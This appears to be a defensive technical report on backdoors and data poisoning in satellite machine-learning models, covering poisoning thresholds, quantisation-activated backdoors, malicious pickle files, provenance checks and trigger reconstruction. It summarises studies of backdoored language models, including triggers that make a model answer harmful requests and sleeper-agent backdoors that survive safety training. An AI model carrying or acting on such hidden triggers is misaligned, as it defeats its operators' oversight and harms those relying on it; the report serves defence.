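Experiments outside remote sensing have used less poisoned data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained simple classifiers on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, with 5 to 20 per cent of the training data poisoned. The trigger worked at least 96.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy on images without the trigger never changed by more than 1.2 points for digits, and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. With 5 per cent of the digit data poisoned, the trigger worked 98.6 per cent of the time on a logistic regression, one of the simplest models tested, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. A small, simple onboard model can therefore still be vulnerable to poisoning.

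Researchers have run similar tests on vision-language models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that did poorly with 1 per cent of the data poisoned all worked reliably at about 5 per cent. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three image triggers on a model with about 7 billion weights. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, two worked more than 90 per cent of the time and the third worked 37 per cent of the time. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, none worked at all.

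### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the main reason not to rely on a safe threshold for poisoned data, such as the 0.1 per cent that the last result might suggest. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the study in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models more text, as is normal practice. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

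The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model. The number of poisoned documents determined whether the backdoor worked, and extra clean text made little difference.

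Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two more sets of tests. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

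The vision-language result at 0.1 per cent does not necessarily conflict with this. In a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples, 0.1 per cent is only 20, which may be too few.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate they could not predict. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones designed to trigger low-stakes behaviour, so it is unclear whether a backdoor that makes a model plan a harmful sequence of actions would need more examples.

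### What carries over to small onboard models

The figure of 250 does not apply to onboard models. The smallest model in the study had 600 million weights and was trained on billions of words, while many onboard models are far smaller and are trained on a few thousand images. The training half of the UC Merced dataset has 1,050 images, and 250 would be 24 per cent of them.

It is more useful to count the examples an outsider could alter than to calculate their share of the total. Adding 200,000 trusted images does not make 2,000 labelled images from an unfamiliar supplier safe. Nobody has established a safe number of unverified images for small satellite-image models, so a team should assume that any block of them could matter.

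The study is more directly relevant to satellites that run language models. The 3.8-billion-weight model mentioned earlier falls within the range of sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, and many missions would fine-tune such a model. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues say that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public websites.

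The evidence is weakest for controllers like InnoCube's. None of these experiments tested one, and a poisoned document has no obvious equivalent in their training, because an attacker would probably change the simulator or the reward function instead.

### Training across several satellites

Federated learning trains one model across several satellites without collecting their data in one place. Each satellite trains its own copy on its own images or telemetry, then sends the resulting changes in its weights to a coordinator, which may be on the ground or on another satellite. The coordinator combines the changes and sends out an updated model. This can save a great deal of radio capacity, but nobody on the ground can inspect the training data. Kotowski and colleagues list federated learning among the reasons an auditor may have no access to the data behind a model.

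The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them, but one compromised satellite can then do a lot of damage. Suppose five satellites propose changing a particular weight by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 3. If the last satellite falsely reports 90 instead of 5, the mean jumps to 20, but the median is still 3. Methods like the median, which limit the effect of a few false contributions, are called robust averaging.

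A cautious attacker would have the compromised satellite report a plausible value, such as 1, instead of 90. The five values then become 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The median falls to 2 and the mean to 2.2, so the median shifts slightly more. The false report doesn't look suspicious, because an honest satellite also sent 1, and the attacker can repeat it in every round. The median also fails if attackers control three of the five satellites, because they can then choose the middle value.

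Honest satellites can disagree as well. Suppose four of the five mostly photograph farmland and the fifth photographs sea ice. The fifth might honestly propose 90 for a weight that helps tell snow from cloud, while the others, which have hardly seen any snow, propose very different values. Taking the median discards the fifth satellite's contribution, so the shared model never learns about ice. The coordinator can't distinguish this report from the malicious one. Satellites in a constellation routinely see different things, so a rule strict enough to exclude every attacker would also exclude some of the most useful data.

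Laboratory tests only partly address this. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) tested a more elaborate form of robust averaging on a standard set of small everyday photographs, varying both the share of malicious participants and how much the participants' data differed. Most versions of the method did about as well as existing methods or better. However, in the tests that varied the share of malicious participants, every participant took part in every round, which satellites with a few short passes a day cannot do. If only three satellites report in a round, one attacker among them supplies a third of the values.

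Mattar, Piranda and colleagues (2025) wrote in *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* that nobody had tested whether federated learning works through radiation hits, power cuts and week-long gaps in contact. An operator who still wants to use it would do better to combine the satellites' model updates on the ground at first, test each new version of the model on trusted images from every region, and store each satellite's updates separately. If a satellite is later found to be compromised, the operator can go back to the last version from before that satellite joined and recombine the other satellites' updates.

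### The checks, in order

The first check is on source records. For each batch of data, the team notes its source, date and version, who has changed it since, and with what software. Shigol and colleagues recommend verifying the source and accepting data only from authenticated senders before any retraining starts. If a supplier later reports a break-in, the team can use these records to find every model that used the supplier's data. But good records don't guarantee that the data is sound. An employee with permission to edit an archive can tamper with it and leave entries that look normal, and anyone who can also edit the records can remove those entries.

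Once the team has chosen its data, it should freeze the dataset and check it against separately stored hashes before each training run, as Weber and Franke advise. The hashes should cover the labels and processing code as well as the images. If they cover only the images, a routine recalibration that changes every image file would leave the team with nothing to compare. Hashes don't detect problems already in the data when it was frozen. This is a serious gap for telemetry models because each month's data becomes a new frozen set, so an attacker only needs to alter the data before the month ends.

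Duplicate labelling can find false labels that were there from the start. Two people who work for different organisations label the same images without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreements. Few teams can do this for every image, so the size of the sample matters. If 1 per cent of the labels are false, a random sample of 300 images has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 250 labels in 100,000 are false, the chance falls to about 53 per cent. Finding a false label doesn't prove an attack, because honest labellers also make mistakes, but a group of errors that share a source, a date or a wrong answer should worry a reviewer.

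Duplicate labelling does not catch clean-label poisoning, even when every image is labelled twice. In this attack, which *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* describes, the attacker subtly alters the images but leaves the labels correct, so both labellers would approve them. Duplicate labelling is also no use for telemetry forecasting, which has no human labels.

An outlier search looks for training examples that differ from the others in their group. Simple statistics take little computation, but attackers can easily evade them. The experiments in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) kept the number of images with each label the same, so counting labels would not have revealed the poisoning. Kotowski and colleagues say that simple statistics and anomaly detection also usually fail to find triggers in telemetry. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor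 Attacks* proposed looking for outliers in the trained model's internal values instead. A poisoned image that looks like an ordinary cloud can produce different internal values from an image of a real cloud, because the model responds to the trigger.

Detectors of this type help but miss some poisoned examples. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports a neural network that found 71 per cent of poisoned examples it had not seen before, and 12 per cent of its alarms were false. Removing 71 per cent of 1,000 poisoned examples would leave 290, which is more than the 250 that were enough in the language-model study. The two experiments are too different to combine exactly, but they show why a filter that removes most of the poisoned examples may not remove the backdoor.

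The last check, which requires the most computation, is to train the model again without a suspect source and compare the two versions. Small differences are normal even between two runs on identical data, so the team should train each version several times. The team also has to compare the versions on inputs that might contain the trigger, such as examples from the suspect source, because both will probably give similar results on ordinary images.

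This check requires the team to already suspect a particular source, and it works best when other sources cover the same regions and types of fault. The team has to return to a version of the model from before the suspect data arrived, so it needs to have kept the old weights and datasets. If it starts from the current weights and only leaves the suspect data out of the next round, the backdoor may remain. The maritime study cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on new data did not reliably remove a backdoor.

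### When the spacecraft itself has changed

All these checks are harder to interpret when the data is supposed to change. Suppose operators start using a new command sequence that switches a heater on every few hours. The telemetry then shows a new temperature pattern, always with the same shape, and the model learns to expect it during the next round of fine-tuning. Kotowski and colleagues give a new command sequence as an example of a harmless "trigger" that a search could turn up, and also mention gradual drift and changes of mission phase. A search for triggers or outliers may find such a pattern without showing whether anyone planted it.

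A spacecraft engineer can often use other records to check whether a pattern in the archived data is real. The command log shows whether operators sent a command at that time. A real heater cycle should also affect the current drawn from the battery and the temperature of nearby parts, while someone who edited the archive may have changed only one measurement. If the ground station kept its original recordings, the engineer can compare them with the archived values. These checks are not conclusive, since a well-informed attacker could time the false pattern to match a real command and alter the related measurements too.

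Operators can leave that stretch of telemetry out of the training data until someone has explained the pattern. If the change turns out to be real, the model will treat normal heater cycles as faults for a while, and the operators will have to put up with the false alarms. If they get tired of the alarms and approve the data without an explanation, they may train the model on data an attacker has tampered with.

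## Accepting a model or software from a supplier

A mission team that buys or downloads a finished model usually can't check the training data, because the supplier keeps it. The team gets a file of weights, software to run the model and a description of both. The file may run an attacker's code when it is opened, and the weights may contain a backdoor. An attacker may also have compromised a library or conversion tool, which can then corrupt a sound model on the team's own computers.

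Passing a check for one of these risks is not evidence that the others are absent. Checking that a file runs no code won't detect backdoored weights, and testing the weights won't detect code in the file that steals passwords. The reviewer should therefore record separate results for the file, the weights and the tools.

### Files that run code when opened

Many suppliers distribute models in pickle, Python's default format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function available to Python. Someone who uploads a model can add their own call, which runs while the model loads, before anyone has tested it.

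*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious pickle models that researchers found on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Some collected details of the computer that opened them, some stole login credentials, and some gave the attacker remote control. One study it cites found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year.

Distributing a model as a pickle file isn't by itself a reason to suspect a supplier. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 45 per cent. More than 500 of the models available only as pickle came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

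Scanners search a pickle file for calls on a list of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues built two test models that got past two leading scanners, one by using calls missing from the lists and the other by reaching a listed call indirectly. A restricted loader permits only approved calls. The restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, rejected at least one model in 15 per cent of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories the researchers sampled. Some library maintainers have switched it off so that their models will load, so an engineer should confirm that it is on in the code that opens the file.

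The tool PickleBall analyses a library's source code to work out which calls its models legitimately need, then blocks the rest. In its developers' test, it stopped all 84 malicious models, some of which were synthetic, and loaded about 80 per cent of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to do damage by combining permitted functions.

Asking for a format that cannot contain executable code is simpler. Hugging Face released one, SafeTensors, in 2022. It stores only the weights and the labels needed to arrange them, and independent auditors have examined it. ONNX, a common format for moving models between tools, permits some operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, although Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks. Repositories often keep an old pickle file beside the SafeTensors copy, so the acceptance team should delete the pickle file before anyone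 loads it by mistake. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, engineers can convert it on an isolated computer that holds no credentials, then wipe the computer.

On most missions, the computer at risk is an engineer's workstation, because a small microcontroller like InnoCube's is unlikely to run Python. The spacecraft is still in danger if that workstation can reach the build system or the signing keys. A satellite with a data-centre chip may well run Python on board and could load the file there.

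### Compromised libraries and tools

Even a harmless model needs a lot of third-party software to train, convert and run it. Weber and Franke use the term "algorithm poisoning" for corruption of the learning algorithm during development. They name these likely sources: professional hackers, state-sponsored groups, competitors, compromised insiders and honest mistakes.

Kratos, a company that sells satellite ground systems, summarises several recent attacks on general-purpose software. In one, attackers took over a maintainer's account for Axios, a JavaScript library for exchanging data over the web. They published versions with a hidden component that ran on installation, collected credentials and allowed remote access. The Shai-Hulud campaign, which began in September 2025, compromised hundreds of packages on npm, the main JavaScript repository, and spread automatically between development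 environments. Attackers also put credential-stealing malware into components of Trivy, a tool for finding vulnerabilities.

None of these attacks is known to have reached a spacecraft, and onboard models rarely depend on JavaScript. The ground segment is more exposed, because some mission-control displays are web applications built from npm packages. The Trivy case is also relevant to acceptance checks, because a security scanner often has wide access to the systems it examines. It should therefore run on a copy of the delivery, on a machine without signing keys.

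The team can reduce its exposure by building offline from stored copies of exact library versions whose hashes it has recorded. Waiting a few weeks before adopting a new release gives other users time to discover if it is malicious, but also delays security fixes.

The tool that converts a model for the onboard processor needs the same control. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that an attacker who controls only the conversion step can plant a backdoor in the model. The attack doesn't involve the training data or process, so a customer could receive a clean model with perfect records and still fly a backdoored one.

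### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A mission that downloads a general model will often fine-tune it on its own images, but this may not remove a rule hidden in the weights. Images without the trigger that activates the rule don't train the model to drop it. Engineers also often freeze most of a model's layers and retrain only the last few, which leaves the frozen weights exactly as the supplier delivered them.

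Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested whether a backdoor survives retraining in *BadNets* (2017), one of the earliest backdoor studies. They planted a backdoor in a classifier of American traffic signs, then retrained the classifier on Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced the retrained model's accuracy by 25 per cent on average. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in language models survived several kinds of safety training and were most persistent in the largest models.

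Some backdoors fade with fine-tuning, like the language-switching one in the study by Souly and colleagues, but fine-tuning can also make the problem worse. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which an attacker put an incomplete backdoor into a general model and the customer's own training completed it. The attacker needed to know something about the customer's task, especially which label to target. A model therefore has to pass its delivery tests again after fine-tuning.

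### How lower precision can activate a backdoor

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, or 256 if the onboard processor uses eight bits per weight. Ma and colleagues give the example of two scaled weights, 10.8 and 11.2, that both become 11. Many slightly different models can therefore produce the same converted file. An attacker who controls the training can use this to produce a model that ignores the trigger at full precision but responds to it after rounding. A customer who tests only the full-precision model will not detect the attack.

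Experiments in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) measured the change. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used a white square as the trigger. They then reduced the precision of the weights from 32 bits to 8 and 4. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Bits per weight | Correct on ordinary images | Attacker's chosen answer when trigger present |
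|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 32 | 83.5% | 14.8% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 82.2% | 91.8% |
| AlexNet | 4 | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32 | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 86.3% | 88.7% |

If the test images were spread evenly over the ten classes, a clean model would give the attacker's chosen answer about 10 per cent of the time, because that answer would be correct for a tenth of the images. Both models are close to that rate at full precision. When MobileNetV2, a design intended for phones and other small devices, was converted to eight bits, it lost half a percentage point of ordinary accuracy, while the trigger's success rate rose from 11 to 86 per cent. An engineer who measured only accuracy after conversion would have approved the model.

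The researchers used everyday photographs and a conspicuous trigger, and they poisoned 20 per cent of the training images. That large share is less of an objection for a bought model than it was for the satellite-image experiments, because the customer can't spot-check the labels in a training set they never see.

Ma and colleagues found a similar result with TensorFlow Lite, Google's standard tool for putting models on small devices. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the trigger worked at most 1.04 per cent of the time before conversion and at least 98.79 per cent after it. Google's team confirmed that adjusting the tool could not prevent the attack, because it results from the general design of this kind of conversion.

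Converting a language model to lower numerical precision can itself activate a backdoor. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tested such an attack on Gemma-2B, an older relative of the Gemma models that have flown on satellites. The attacker's chosen keyword appeared in 0.07 per cent of answers at full precision and in 92.9 per cent after conversion to eight bits. The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, from 39.0 to 39.3. Someone who read a few of the converted model's answers would easily notice this backdoor, because it needs no secret input.

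Other ways of shrinking a model carry the same risk. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* also activated backdoors by pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. The paper derives a limit below which compression cannot change a model's answer for a given image:

γ > √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

Here γ is the gap between the model's score for its chosen class and its score for the runner-up, ‖Δθ‖ is the overall size of the change in the weights, and L is how strongly the scores respond to such changes. In one pruning test, the gap was 2.55. Deleting 10 per cent of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, so the answer could not change. Deleting 11 per cent gave 5.40, so the guarantee no longer held, although the answer did not change until the researchers deleted 17 per cent. The calculation relied on an estimated L and covers one image at a time, so it gives no guarantee for an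 image containing a trigger that nobody has tried.

Yang and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no examples of the trigger. It measures how far conversion moves each weight, shifts the original weights slightly in the opposite direction, and converts the result. In one eight-bit test, this cut the trigger's success rate from 98.24 to 0.14 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. The repair worked less well on MobileNetV2 at four bits, where the trigger still succeeded 9 to 18 per cent of the time.

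The published procedure is also hard to apply, because it involves trying several sizes of shift and choosing the one that best suppresses the trigger, which a mission can't measure without knowing the trigger. The repair does not cover backdoors that are already active at full precision, or conversion tools supplied by an attacker. Ma and colleagues recommend a simpler repair, adding random noise to the weights before conversion. It often helped in tests by Yang and colleagues, but in one four-bit case the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time.

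### Testing the exact file that will fly

These results are a strong reason to test the converted file, but the original is still needed. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detection methods on models with an ordinary backdoor, one that is active at every precision. One method detected the backdoor in the full-precision models, but none did after eight-bit conversion, even though the trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

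The study covers one type of attack and one model design. The conversion tool that Pandey and Ye used rounds only certain kinds of layer, probably just the last one in their design. The detector may have failed because of how the tool handles its calculations rather than because the weights lost precision. Either way, a team that scanned only the converted file would have missed the backdoor.

The contract should therefore require the supplier to deliver the full-precision weights as well as any converted version. The team can search the full-precision weights for hidden triggers, since most detection methods were designed for full precision. It can then test the behaviour of the exact file that will fly. It should run those tests on a copy of the onboard computer with the same software versions, because some software optimises a model again when loading it. The team then records the hash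 of the tested file and compares it with the hash of the file prepared for upload. If it later converts the weights with a newer version of the conversion tool, it repeats the tests.

Conversion is also a good step to repeat independently. Two engineers can convert the same weights on separate machines, using copies of the tool from different sources, and compare the hashes of the converted files. If the tool is deterministic, a mismatch means that a machine, setting or copy of the tool needs investigation. The comparison won't detect a fault that both copies share. For a small controller, a short program could also check that the tool rounded every weight to the nearest permitted value. Some legitimate tools deliberately round certain weights the other way to preserve accuracy, so an exception needs an explanation but doesn't prove an attack.

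### What signatures and build records establish

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A large model may consist of dozens of files, so the tool computes a hash for each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The buyer then uses the tool to recompute the hashes and check the signature. If anyone has changed, added or removed a file, the check fails.

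A supplier can sign with an ordinary secret key or use Sigstore, a free service that spares it from storing a key for years. The signer logs in to Sigstore through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and the service issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and names the account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log whose past entries nobody can change without detection. The buyer must check that the named account belongs to the supplier, since an attacker can produce a valid signature from their own account. A defence customer that doesn't want its purchases in a public log can use ordinary keys or run a private version of the service.

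A build record states what built a file and from which inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for these records. At its first level, the supplier provides a record. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also prevents the build from accessing its signing key, so malicious code in one project can't forge a record. For a model, the recorded inputs should include dataset hashes, training code, settings and starting weights.

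SLSA records usually follow a format from in-toto, a project whose tools can also check a whole sequence of steps. The project owner first signs a plan of who does what. For example, the data team freezes the dataset, the training team produces the weights and the flight team converts them. Each team signs a list of the files it received and the files it produced. The buyer's software then checks that the right team signed each step and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. This would detect a swap of the weights between training and conversion.

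A reproducible build goes further, because someone else repeats the work and gets an identical file. This is practical for many ordinary programs but difficult for model training. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, and the small rounding differences build up until the final weights differ. A team can still ask for a reproducible conversion of the trained model where reproducible training is unrealistic.

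A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were created for software but can now describe models and datasets too. A useful entry for an onboard model gives its version and hash, the model it was fine-tuned from, each dataset with its source and hash, and the conversion tool.

| Tool | What it establishes | Whom the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
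| SafeTensors | Loading the file runs no code stored in it | Developers of the loading software |
| Model signature | The named signer approved these exact files | The signer, and whoever vouches for the signer's identity |
| SLSA record | A particular build service made the file from the listed inputs | The operator of the build service |
| in-toto records | The approved teams signed for each step, and the files match from one step to the next | The author of the plan and every team that signs |
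| Reproducible build | The stated inputs and tools really do produce this file | An independent rebuilder, and the makers of any tools both sides share |
| Bill of materials | The supplier declares these components, datasets and models | The supplier, for accuracy and completeness |

As of late 2026, no space mission is publicly known to have used model signing, SLSA, in-toto or a reproducible build for an onboard model. Operators rarely publish such details, so some missions may use these tools without saying so. Missions that fly Gemma may have started from SafeTensors files, since Google publishes the weights in that format. Bills of materials have made the most visible progress, though for software in general, not models. Space ISAC, an industry group that shares information about threats to space systems, has a task force on them, but Kratos describes adoption as uneven, particularly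 among old systems and specialist suppliers.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose a supplier sells a fire-detection model to several satellite operators. A worker at its labelling contractor has labelled burning forests as fire-free wherever a certain pattern appears nearby. The supplier, unaware of this, trains the model, gets good accuracy on its test images and signs the model.

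Even if an operator carries out every provenance check, the satellite will still ignore some fires, because the poisoning happened before the supplier signed the model. The SafeTensors file opens safely, the signature belongs to the supplier, the build record identifies the correct training run, and the bill of materials correctly lists the contractor's images.

Eight months later, the contractor discovers what its employee did and warns the supplier. The records are now valuable, because they allow the supplier and its customers to trace the bad images forward:

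1. The supplier searches its bills of materials for the hash of the contractor's images and finds every training run that used them.
2. The build records link those runs to the weights they produced, and to later versions fine-tuned from those weights.
3. Each operator's conversion records link the supplier's weights to the files that the operator prepared for flight.
4. The operators' upload logs show which spacecraft received those files.

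If the supplier has released six versions and the bad images first appear in the third, the operators need to deal with the third and any later version that was trained on the images or derived from the third. A satellite still running the second version is not affected by these images, and operators of the other satellites could reasonably consider rolling back to it. The upload dates also show which months of fire reports an operator should compare with reports from other satellites.

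Operators often lose track of which supplier weights a model came from when it is converted to another format. The converted file has a different hash from the supplier's weights, so an operator who kept only the new hash can't match the file to a supplier's warning about the original. Fine-tuning causes the same problem. The operator has to record which file each new version was made from at the time, because it may be impossible to work out years later.

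Operators can use these records to find the spacecraft that carry an exposed model, but not to determine whether the model learned the hidden rule or what the trigger is. The records also help only after someone discovers the poisoning. Without the contractor's warning, the operators would have had no reason to search them, even though they were complete.

### When the supplier will not disclose data or code

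Suppliers have legitimate reasons to keep training data and source code private, including customer contracts and licences. A buyer can still ask for an independent evaluator to examine the data and code under a confidentiality agreement, if necessary on the supplier's premises. Hammadeh, Hamad and colleagues, in *Designing Secure Space Systems*, argue that security testers find the most vulnerabilities when they have the source code and documentation. They list 20 published vulnerabilities in space software, including NASA's CryptoLib and its Open MCT mission-control display, and say that testers with this access found every one they disclosed.

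The comparison favours open access partly because the testers worked on open-source products, while most space software is closed-source. The vulnerabilities were also faults in readable code, unlike a backdoor in a model's weights. For a model, access to the training data, training settings and earlier versions of the weights would probably be more useful than access to the code alone.

Several other requests reveal little about the supplier's data or methods:

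- **Dataset hashes.** The supplier signs a list of hashes without handing over the data. If one of its sources later reports tampering, the supplier can't quietly claim to have used different files. Separate hashes for each batch are more useful than one hash for everything.
- **Names of base models and contractors.** A buyer who knows which public model the supplier started from, and who labelled the images, can watch for warnings about them.
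- **Full-precision weights and conversion settings.** With these, the buyer can repeat the conversion and search the original for triggers. A supplier worried about copying can offer supervised access.
- **Unlimited testing with the buyer's own images.** The buyer chooses the images and doesn't tell the supplier in advance, so nobody can tune the model to pass.
- **Escrow.** An independent company stores the data, code and weights, and releases them if the supplier closes or a serious incident occurs. The buyer should have someone confirm that the deposit is complete and can rebuild the model.
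- **Incident notices.** The supplier promises to report any compromise of its data, tools or accounts within a fixed number of days, for as long as the satellite operates.

A written assurance that a model contains no backdoor is weaker evidence than any of these, because a supplier acting in good faith would sign one for the poisoned fire model without knowing about the backdoor. The assurance may still help the buyer recover costs afterwards. If the supplier refuses to provide access or hashes or to allow testing, the reviewer should record the model's origin as unknown and recommend it only for work in which a hidden failure would do little harm. The buyer should therefore choose another model for a satellite that is a region's only source of fire warnings.

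## Testing a model for hidden triggers before upload

Good records don't show that a model is free of backdoors, so the team also has to test the model itself before upload.

### What random tests can rule out

If a team tests a cloud filter on 3,000 randomly chosen images and it gets every one right, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the filter gets fewer than about one image in 1,000 wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of getting all 3,000 right, and a filter with a higher error rate would have a smaller chance.

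That limit applies only to images drawn from the same mix as the test images, and that mix usually won't include the trigger. Even if the trigger occurred naturally in one image in a million, 3,000 test images would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The team would need about three million images for a 95 per cent chance.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model to approve loans. The bank can easily confirm the model's accuracy on past applications, but it would still miss a backdoor that guarantees approval when an applicant makes a tiny change to the form, such as altering a few digits of the requested amount. The supplier could then sell applicants the change they need.

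Guessing triggers at random is no better, because a five-by-five square of black or white pixels can form more than 33 million patterns, even before varying the colour, size or position. Defenders therefore use the model's weights to guide the search.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction means searching a suspect model for the input pattern that activates its backdoor. Many current methods build on Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each answer the classifier can give, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to ordinary images that makes the classifier give that answer. It starts with a rough pattern, adds it to a batch of images and uses the model's weights to calculate how to adjust each pixel of the pattern to make the chosen answer more likely. It repeats this many times while keeping the pattern small.

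Making a clean model label pictures of sea, forest and desert as "cloud" should require a large change to the pictures. If a small patch is enough, and forcing any other label takes a much larger patch, the small patch may be a trigger.

Reconstruction depends on the trigger being small and consistent, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Dräger and colleagues used a faint pattern that covers the whole satellite image, so a search for a small patch could miss it. Reconstruction can also fail when several triggers lead to the same answer, or when the trigger looks like normal data.

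Telemetry forecasting needs a different search because a forecaster outputs a series of numbers, with no label such as "cloud" to target. The backdoors in ESA's *Trojan Horse Hunt*, the competition behind the earlier example of poisoned telemetry, make a model repeat the trigger in its forecast, so a defender can look for that repetition.

### The fixed-point idea

Let X be a stretch of recent telemetry, f(X) the model's forecast from it, and T the hidden trigger. If the backdoor adds a copy of the trigger to the forecast, then:

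f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T

The defender doesn't know T but can try any pattern d and measure how much it changes the forecast. Call that change G(d):

G(d) = f(X + d) − f(X)

If d is the trigger T, the first equation gives G(T) ≈ f(X) + T − f(X) = T. G returns the pattern it was given, so the trigger is a fixed point of G.

For example, if the trigger is T = (2, −1, 3) and the normal forecast is (10, 10, 10), the forecast with the trigger present is (12, 9, 13). Subtracting the normal forecast from this gives T.

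A defender can sometimes improve a wrong guess by using the response as the next guess. Suppose that, for guesses near this trigger, the response falls halfway between the guess and the trigger. A guess of (1, 0, 2) produces (1.5, −0.5, 2.5), and trying that produces (1.75, −0.75, 2.75). After five rounds, every number is within about 0.03 of the right value.

The fixed-point method can fail in three ways. An empty guess, (0, 0, 0), changes nothing, so the method returns (0, 0, 0) for every model, clean or poisoned. For some triggers, repeating the process moves nearby guesses away from the trigger instead of toward it. And if the backdoor responds to the trigger with something other than a copy of it, such as a sudden drop of five units across the whole forecast, G(T) is (−5, −5, −5) and repeating the process leads away from the trigger. The method can therefore refine a good guess for one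 kind of backdoor, but a defender still needs another way to find that guess.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

The contest ran from May 29 to August 29, 2025, and Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. The organisers withheld the fine-tuning data to simulate a security check on a newly fine-tuned model before it enters service, when an auditor may not have that data.

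The data covered 14 years of readings, taken every ten minutes, from three telemetry channels of a real ESA mission. The organisers first trained a clean forecasting model with 12.7 million weights. Its design, N-HiTS, is a candidate for use at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt. The model takes 400 readings from each channel (nearly three days of telemetry) and forecasts the next 400.

The organisers then fine-tuned this model separately to make 45 test models. Forty-four each contained a different trigger, and one, fine-tuned only on clean data, had none. Every trigger was 75 readings long, or twelve and a half hours, and affected one, two or all three channels. They poisoned only one thirtieth of the original dataset to plant each trigger. When its trigger was absent, a poisoned model behaved almost exactly like the clean one.

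Contestants had to submit all 225 values of each trigger, 75 for each of three channels. The error measure for one trigger was:

error = average of min(|true value − submitted value| ÷ R, 1)

R is the trigger's range, the difference between its highest and lowest values, counting zero as one of the values. Dividing by R puts large and small triggers on the same scale, and the cap of 1 keeps one extreme value from dominating. For the three-number trigger above, R is 3 − (−1) = 4. A submission of (1.5, −0.5, 2.5) is off by 0.5 in each place, so its error is 0.125. An empty submission would score 0.5.

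In the contest, an empty submission had an error of only 0.173, because most triggers left at least one channel untouched and the correct answer for an untouched channel is zero. The baseline for judging errors is therefore 0.173, not 1. The final ranking used the average over 30 of the test models, and teams received feedback on the other 15 during the contest.

| Submission | Average error | Computing time for all 45 models |
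|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 0.173 | None |
| Organisers' baseline, adapted from Neural Cleanse | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Shared notebook that many teams copied | 0.098 | About 7 hours |
| Second place, a team from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna | 0.051 | About 1 hour |
| Winner, Ambros Marzetta of Swisscom | 0.044 | About 13 hours |

The winner's error was 74 per cent lower than that of an empty answer, while the baseline's was only 13 per cent lower. About 1,400 people registered and 217 teams submitted entries. Half of those teams beat the empty answer and about a third beat the baseline, largely because one contestant had published a good method. Only 14 teams improved on that method.

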